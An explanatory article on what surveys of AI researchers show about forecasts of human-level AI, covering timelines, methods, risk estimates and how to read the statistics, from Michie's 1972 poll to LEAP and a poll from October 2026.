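# Can experts forecast the direction of AI development? What surveys of researchers show

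## What researchers are asked to predict about AI

In surveys, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers estimate when machines will reach some level of ability, which methods will get them there and what will follow. The earliest known poll dates from 1972. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading AI journals. Its results are usually reported as a single year. In the latest round, with answers from December 2024, that year was 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents taken together saw a 50% chance that by then machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

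Individual researchers disagree far more than a single forecast year suggests. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought that nobody could ever build it. Colleagues can disagree widely too. According to a second-hand account in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, one researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, expected AI to drive substantial economic growth in 10 to 15 years, while another expected this to take 30 to 35 years or more. *Artificial General Intelligence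 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Timing, methods and consequences

Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. A forecast of AI's direction can be about timing, methods or consequences, and a person can be right about one and wrong about the others.

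Most headlines are about timing, meaning the year in which machines will have a given ability. Timing questions need to define the event carefully, because a laboratory can have a capable system years before it is widely used. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. The two Epoch researchers were predicting when an economic effect would occur, so the gap between their forecasts may come as much from different views of the economy as from different views of the technology.

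Some questions for researchers are about which methods will advance AI. Today's leading systems are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) presents two views of them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks these models are not intelligent and is working on a different kind of system. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, thinks their reasoning keeps getting more general but that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. For a planner deciding which research to fund, knowing which view is right may be more useful than knowing when advances will come.

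Consequences are the hardest to isolate, because a person's view of what AI will do to jobs depends on how capable they expect it to be. Conditional questions help by asking what would happen if AI reached a given level, which people can agree on even if they differ widely on how likely that level is. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and forecasting tournaments, worked with economists on one such study, described in Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. Its 69 economists gave "rapid" progress by 2030 a 14% chance on average. They estimated that such progress would reduce the share of Americans in the labour force from about 61.9% to 59.3%. In a pilot with the same institute, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 other skilled forecasters what would follow if AI could automate AI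 research. Some people expect this would transform the economy, while others doubt the effect would be so dramatic.

### How to state and score a forecast

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI was 5 to 10 years away. A few months later he estimated "2030 plus or minus a year". In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, presented the two statements as a contradiction. He accepted Hassabis's definition of AGI (a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans) but said it would not arrive this decade. The two ranges meet at 2031, and Hassabis gave no probability for either, so it is hard to say how much he had changed his position or how much he and Marcus disagree.

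A probability distribution over years shows how unsure a researcher is about when a milestone will arrive, which is called *within-expert uncertainty*. Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2045 and 90% by the end of 2090. That puts 40% on 2031 to 2045, 40% on 2046 to 2090, and 10% on later years or never. A wider gap between the early and late dates means the researcher is less certain. ESPAI respondents give three such pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone.

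*Between-expert disagreement* is the spread between different people's forecasts. The median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, does not show this spread. If five researchers give 50% years of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2100 and 2300, their median is 2040. Five others who nearly agree, answering 2038, 2039, 2040, 2041 and 2042, have the same median. The means differ, at 2101 for the first group and 2040 for the second. Real surveys look more like the first group. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median 50% year of 2040 from answers collected in 2012 and 2013, but a mean of 2081 and a standard deviation of 153 years, since respondents could pick any year up to 5000.

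Calibration and the Brier score are two common ways to judge forecasts once the outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not.

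Calibration and the Brier score can rank forecasters differently. Suppose that five of ten yes-or-no questions turn out yes. Someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely, and has an average Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Another forecaster gives 90% to the five events that happen and 10% to the five that don't. This forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, since all the events given 90% happened, but has a much better score of 0.01.

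Both measures need questions whose outcomes are known, and there are hardly any for AGI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A big survey does not help much, because thousands of answers about one milestone all depend on the same event, which will provide only one test of each respondent's accuracy.

### Building systems and forecasting them

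AI researchers are worth asking because they know what current methods can do and where those methods fail, and they have seen which earlier obstacles were overcome and which remain. But the date of a milestone also depends on investment, the supply of chips, regulation and discoveries that nobody has made yet. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the report on the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors.

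Part of the reason is that researchers get little feedback on long-range forecasts. They find out within days or weeks whether an experiment worked as expected, but someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years may retire before learning whether the prediction was right, and so cannot learn from being wrong. Superforecasters, by contrast, are selected for their accuracy on questions that have already closed. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report on a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions repeatedly, the company Good Judgment adds the best performers on its public forecasting site to its pool of superforecasters, who have stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. That skill may not carry over to AI, but the ESPAI respondents were not selected for accuracy at all, since they qualified by publishing research.

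The standard cautionary example is John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, according to a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec cited by Open Philanthropy (2016). Moravec's account was written 25 years later and describes a goal rather than a probability estimate, so it is weak evidence of how McCarthy would have answered a survey. It does show that someone who knew the technology as well as anyone could still set a goal that missed by decades.

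Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, calls the answers rough estimates in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She considers them more useful as a prompt for careful analysis than as exact numbers to act on. She argues that they are still worth collecting because anyone who decides whether to rush a technology or regulate it already relies on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess.

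### The surveys of 1972 to 2013

The British AI researcher Donald Michie published the first such guesses in 1973, from a poll taken the year before. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence had estimated how long it would take for a computer to show adult human-level intelligence. Müller and Bostrom reprint the answers as percentages, but the column adds up to 62, so the figures are probably head counts: one person chose 10 years, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that the poll seems to have offered only five options, so a person with thirty-five years in mind may have rounded up to fifty.

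Michie's respondents also answered early versions of the other two questions, about methods and consequences. They estimated when brain research would contribute to machine intelligence, and they rated the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered the takeover question thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. It is not known how the respondents were recruited, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll.

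Participants were more sceptical in 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the summer project that launched the field. They voted on the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 50 were for "more than 50 years", 50 for "never", and 23 for a date within the next 50 years. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports two cautions from the researcher Luke Muehlhauser: many of the voters were probably students, and some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. Another vote that day makes the second caution more plausible. Only 15 of 110 voters (14%) chose "never" when asked how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Voters who expected people to simulate human thought eventually had little reason to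 say that machines would never simulate human intelligence, unless they took "every other aspect" to include something beyond thought.

Neither poll let respondents express uncertainty. Small surveys at conferences in 2009 and 2011 began to ask for probabilities, and the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom then did the same with four larger groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is easier to meet than ESPAI's definition of the same term, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

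| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Two conferences on AGI and its impacts | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
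| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

The headline year of 2040 depends a good deal on who replied. People at the AGI conferences, who were committed to general AI as a research goal, gave 72 of the 170 responses, and the other three groups all had medians eight to ten years later. Müller and Bostrom also left "never" out of their averages. That answer was chosen by 4.1% for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date. Counting it as later than any year could have made the medians later, but not earlier.

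The 31% in the last column is the average probability respondents gave to HLMI turning out badly for humanity in the long run, not the share of respondents who expected that. It includes 18% for an "extremely bad" outcome, described in the questionnaire as existential catastrophe. The average for that outcome was 8% among the most-cited authors and 24% among the AGI conference attendees.

Respondents could choose as many methods as they liked. Cognitive science came first, with 47.9%. Artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%) came fourth, fifth and sixth. The language models that came later were more or less the result of combining those three, but respondents did not single them out. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches respondents favoured and the dates they gave.

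Some people refused to take part on principle. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher best known for arguing that AI research rested on a mistake, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the published dates are too early. Müller and Bostrom tried to check this by pressing 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered, too few to show whether sceptics were underrepresented.

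A review by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) found that most of the early surveys had a similar weakness, because their respondents were mainly not AI scientists or were enthusiasts for human-level AI. For ESPAI, Grace and colleagues instead invited every author they could reach who had published at a fixed list of leading venues, and the invitation did not mention risk.

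## When researchers expect human-level AI

ESPAI respondents have forecast an earlier date for HLMI in each new round. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, and by 2042 in the answers from December 2024. The expected wait for that 50% chance fell from 45 years to 18, although only eight years had passed.

| Answers collected | Venues whose authors AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Year of a 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
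|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| June to August 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the page that presents the latest round, and the four dates come from Portfolio (2026). For the 2022 round, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave a preliminary date of 2059, and the later journal report by Grace and colleagues gave 2060, so some accounts describe the fall to 2047 as 12 years and others as 13. The fall is the largest change in the series by either count, and it came in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT.

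### Who answered

The first two rounds went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. In 2022 another team was also running a survey, so AI Impacts divided the previous year's authors at random between the two projects. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people and 17% replied.

In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 92% of the people who had published at the six venues in 2022. Of these 20,066 addresses, 18,459 worked. In a pilot, the team offered payment to 1,003 authors and nothing to another 1,003. After comparing the response rates, it offered everyone $50, and 15% of the people it reached took part.

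For the latest round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered. The 2042 estimate is the newest in the series, but respondents gave it before any of the AI models of 2025 and 2026 were released.

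Each round draws a new sample, so a change in the expected date could reflect a change in who replied. Grace and colleagues checked this for 2023 and found that the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar views to the full sample, so the four extra venues probably do not explain the 13-year fall. This check does not cover people who have never published at any of the surveyed venues, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies.

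Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that people with a cause to promote did not dominate the sample. It also means few answers came from people who had studied the question closely.

### What respondents estimated

The HLMI question covers every task except those for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could be feasible in a year when most people still have jobs because firms have not yet bought or trusted the machines. They were also told to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so their dates don't account for the possibility that, say, a war halts research.

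The word "every" means that the hardest task for machines sets the date, however early they master the others. In 2023 respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to building a payment website from scratch, with each person answering for four. For all but six of the 39 tasks, the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance within ten years. Someone can expect machines to do most of these tasks within a decade and, without contradiction, still put HLMI in the 2040s or later.

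In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question. Another 774 answered a nearly equivalent question about full automation of labour (FAOL), and their combined forecast was 2116. Headlines usually give the HLMI forecast, which is earlier.

About half of the HLMI group gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave their probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. If one respondent's curve is at 80% in 2047 and another's is at 20%, the average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the pair's headline year even though neither would have given it as their own 50% year.

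Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question. The two figures agree less than they appear to, because each projection covers one area of AI, while HLMI requires human-level performance in all of them. The method also assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

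Some respondents also estimated what would follow HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The median estimates for a dramatic speedup in technological progress (by a factor of ten, for example) were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

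### The range of answers in 2023

In the 2023 data, the combined forecast gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. The 50% year alone doesn't show this wide spread, which includes a one-in-five chance that HLMI still won't exist in 2110.

The individual answers show how far apart the respondents were, which even the full curve does not show because averaging mixes each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement between people. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, gives the spread of the answers before any curve-fitting. In the table below, 15% of respondents gave an answer at or below the low figure and 15% gave one at or above the high figure.

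| Question about HLMI, October 2023 | Low (15th percentile) | Median | High (85th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The second row is the easiest to compare with the headline. Counting from 2023, the low answer is 2030, the median 2043 and the high answer 2073. Three in ten respondents gave answers at or beyond either end of this range. A few gave numbers so large that the mean was 1,310 years.

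The last row comes from the respondents who gave probabilities. Some of them gave a 95% chance of HLMI by 2063 and others gave 10%, even though they publish at the same conferences and read the same papers. The two groups' answers also differed. The first group's median answer was that HLMI would reach a 50% chance in 20 years, while the second group's median probability for 20 years was 30%. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so the format of the question must account for much of that difference.

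Adamczewski also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and calculated the range of probabilities that the middle half of respondents gave for particular years. A quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and a quarter gave it more than 60%. By 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. These ranges overstate the disagreement about HLMI alone because they mix two questions with very different typical answers, but the table shows that the disagreement about HLMI is still large.

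When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities respondents gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, they formed two large clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. The HLMI answers did not split this way for any year. The average HLMI answer is therefore close to what many respondents said, while the average FAOL answer can fall between the two clusters and represent neither.

In the official chart of the 2023 results, the narrow band around the average curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average, not the range of expert opinion, as a casual reader might assume. It shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and it would get narrower with more respondents even if they disagreed just as much. Grace and colleagues point out that the band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, and that opinions had not converged. According to Adamczewski, a band wide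 enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

### Other surveys and forecasts from the same years

In 2019, between the first two ESPAI rounds, another team surveyed much the same population. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. The team changed the definition of HLMI, calling it "human-level" rather than "high-level" machine intelligence, and AI Impacts warns against comparing its forecast directly with those of 2016 and 2022.

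For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues recontacted people from the 2016 round and matched 49 individuals' answers across the two surveys. They believe nobody had done this before in a forecast of AI progress. Matching answers helps researchers tell whether people changed their minds or different people replied. However, 49 is a small group, and people willing to answer a second time may not be typical.

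Forecasters outside these surveys gave dates in a similar range at the time. Grace and colleagues list several of these forecasts, some for AGI and some for AI that transforms the economy. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, had a median of 2043. The median on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2039 in 2023 but had dropped to 2031 by 2025, so comparisons between forecasts made at different times require caution.

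### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people new questions about once a month and sometimes repeats an old one. It covers a broader group than ESPAI. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, and it also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

The advantage of a fixed panel is that changes in the results come from people changing their minds. In the panel's first wave, in the summer of 2025, participants forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. Of these participants, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the question again in the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI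 Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

The eighth wave also included a question about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

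Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system exists, and the year in which they expected this if it happened. The institute can settle the question by polling the panel, but the answers are not direct estimates of when such a system would exist, because a system could meet the definition for some time before most panellists accepted that it did.

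The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it would, the median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100. Because they put the chance of that at 80%, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057.

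These figures are rough, because multiplying two medians does not always give the median of the products. Suppose that three experts give AGI before 2100 a 60%, 80% and 95% chance, and that their conditional chances for 2050 are 90%, 30% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 54%, 24% and 47.5%, with a median of 47.5%. An exact figure would require multiplying each panellist's two answers and then taking the median.

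A date in the late 2050s is surprising next to ESPAI's 2042, because the LEAP panellists answered sixteen months later, after more progress, and their milestone is easier in several ways. It leaves out physical work, allows the machine to fail at a tenth of the tasks and lets it cost more than a person. Other features make the LEAP milestone harder to reach, including the requirement that the system be on sale and the wait for a majority of the panel to agree. Who answered also matters, since economists and policy researchers may expect slower progress than people who build AI systems. The published medians cannot separate these explanations, so the gap is weak evidence that the two groups disagree about the technology itself.

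Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and their median year was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. That difference is small compared with the experts' middle range, which runs from 2039 to 2065. The groups also forecast when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

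The experts thought AI could change society without reaching AGI. On average, they gave a 70% chance that AI's impact would at least match that of electricity by 2040. Their answers to the AGI question imply only about a 20% chance that the panel would agree AGI existed by 2039. So for much of the 70%, they must have had in mind systems that fall short of the AGI definition, or that the panel has not yet recognised as meeting it.

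Experts in LEAP also disagreed more than the medians show. In a summary of the early results, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quarter of experts forecast that AI-discovered drugs would make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the bottom quarter forecast 10%. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

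The same summary wrongly states that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would choose this scenario as the closest match to the state of AI. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose a scenario may think there is almost no chance that most of the panel will. LEAP's wording is easy to misread. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute's own report made the same mistake and was later corrected. The AGI question does not have this problem, since panellists gave a probability that a majority would agree.

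### The October 2026 poll

The most recent answers come from the Cybernews poll, which surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including papers that had not been peer reviewed. In the poll, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and, according to Playtech, 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 68 people (66%) thought that AGI already existed or would exist by about the end of 2031.

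This is far earlier than the dates from ESPAI or LEAP, for at least three possible reasons. The respondents had seen nearly two more years of progress than the last ESPAI group. They were also judging an easier milestone, because the Cybernews definition does not require a system to do every task and sets no limit on cost. Finally, the sample is small, and people who respond to a news outlet's online poll are unlikely to be a random selection of AI researchers. Even if the 103 were, the share who think that AGI exists could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%.

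The 23 people who said that AGI already exists were judging current systems rather than forecasting. The 25 who expected AGI within two years had the same systems and the same definition, so at least part of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is about how to judge existing systems. The respondents were more cautious about superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best human experts across many intellectual fields. Only 5.9% thought it already existed, while 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years.

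## Disagreement about methods, risks and the right pace

Researchers who expect AGI in the same year may still disagree about which methods will produce it. Much recent progress has come from scaling, or training similar models with more data and computing power. If scaling is enough to reach AGI, the date depends largely on money and chips. If it isn't, the date also depends on new discoveries, which are much harder to forecast.

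### Whether current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report that 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. According to AAAI (2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 participants, two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

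The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. Respondents may also have had different ideas of how much a method can change before it stops being one of the "current AI approaches", a phrase that covers more than language models. For example, a language model that uses a calculator for arithmetic could count as a current approach or a new one.

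According to The Decoder, the report described the AI systems of the time as struggling with long-term planning, unable to keep learning after training, lacking structured memory of past events and poor at reasoning about causes. Sceptics take such weaknesses as signs that the basic design is wrong. Someone more optimistic about scaling could agree that all these weaknesses exist but expect larger models, or models with modest additions, to overcome them.

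Many respondents wanted to bring back more symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs follow explicit rules and logic. In total, 61.8% said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, and 24.8% said at least three-quarters. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports this as a majority view that neural networks alone will not reach human-level intelligence. But there is no agreed way to measure what fraction of a system is symbolic, so the percentages are better evidence of sympathy for the approach than of how much of it is needed.

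In the more recent Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% that current methods might be enough and 19.4% that they are enough, according to Playtech. This does not show that scepticism has fallen from the 76% in the AAAI survey, because the two surveys asked different questions of different samples. A person who expects AGI to come from a long series of modest improvements would probably count as a sceptic in the AAAI survey but not in the Cybernews poll.

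Some people think that AGI needs a breakthrough but do not expect a long wait. In the Cybernews poll of 103 people, 54 said that AGI needs a breakthrough, and 68 said that it already exists or will within five years. At least 19 people (54 + 68 − 103) must therefore have said both. Most of them may expect the breakthrough soon.

Other answers are harder to reconcile. While 23 people said that AGI already exists, only 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it. At least three people therefore said that AGI exists without saying that current methods can produce it. They may have answered quickly, or they may think of the newest systems as the breakthrough. A difference of a few points between two answers means little in a poll of this size.

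Researchers can also misjudge what their colleagues think about scaling. In May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT launched, Julian Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey among researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of disputed statements and guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques, using the resources that could become available this century, would solve practically any important problem in the field. 17% of respondents agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47% would.

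Respondents made the opposite mistake about older ideas. About half thought that solving the field's problems would require building in knowledge of how language is structured, and they underestimated how many colleagues agreed. A newcomer who relied on these researchers' estimates would have thought that belief in scaling was nearly three times as common as it was. The same kind of error could affect LEAP's question about AGI, because panellists have to predict when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists.

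### The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment

Each ESPAI round includes questions about the worst outcomes. In the most general one, respondents estimate the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026). In December 2024, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio.

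The mean is higher than the median because most people gave low probabilities and a minority gave very high ones. If ten respondents answered 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 80%, their median would be 10% and their mean 18.3%, as in the survey. If the most worried respondent answered 20% instead of 80%, the mean would fall to 12.3% but the median would still be 10%. Answers are often skewed this way when people judge an unlikely event, because nobody can answer below 0% but they can answer far above 10%.

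Like Müller and Bostrom's 31%, these figures are average or typical probabilities, not shares of researchers. AI Impacts asked three versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment and received 1,489 answers in total. In 51% of them, the probability given was 10% or higher, and in 26% it was 25% or higher.

The median for the general question doubled from 5% in October 2023 to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of them change their answers. In the combined 2024 answers, two dozen people changing from 10% to 5% would have brought the median below 10%. The two surveys are consistent with a modest increase in concern, but not with researchers becoming twice as worried.

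The general question has no deadline, so a respondent may be thinking of the next decade or the next few centuries. It also combines extinction with outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so two respondents can give the same answer even if they sharply disagree about which is more likely. AI Impacts does not think the result depends on one particular wording, because three of four related questions in 2023 had a median of 5% and the other had a median of 10%.

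The results do depend on who answers. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the general question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the ESPAI respondents. But a gap that wide shows that a survey of people with a special interest in AI risk could easily produce a much higher figure than a survey of authors at AI conferences.

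Many respondents who worried about extinction were hopeful on balance. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought HLMI was more likely to have good results than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. Few respondents were confident in either direction, so sorting researchers into optimists and "doomers" misdescribes most of them.

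Later surveys found similarly mixed expectations. In LEAP's eighth wave, in spring 2026, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In the same wave, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. In the Cybernews poll, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29.1% expected it to be bad, including 9.7% who expected an extremely negative effect.

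### What researchers worry about most

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* how the team sorted 3,718 answers by topic. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

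Karanam presents the result as a correction to media coverage of extinction. It is evidence that few researchers think of extinction first, but no topic came close to a majority, and the most frequent was only about three times as common as existential risk. The existential-risk figure also depends on how the team defined its categories. The team counted the alignment and control of AI (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately, though both overlap with what ESPAI respondents were judging. The three topics together cover 8.4%, or less if some answers fell under more than one.

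*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found equally scattered concerns. It reports a Delphi study conducted in late 2025, in which 272 experts answered anonymously, saw the ratings and reasons that others gave, and could then revise their own answers. The study had three rounds and covered 24 risks, from privacy violations to AI-enabled weapons.

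Each expert chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for the next five years. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%), followed by the concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities (21.6% each). Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, so the leading risk was only about twice as popular as expected by chance.

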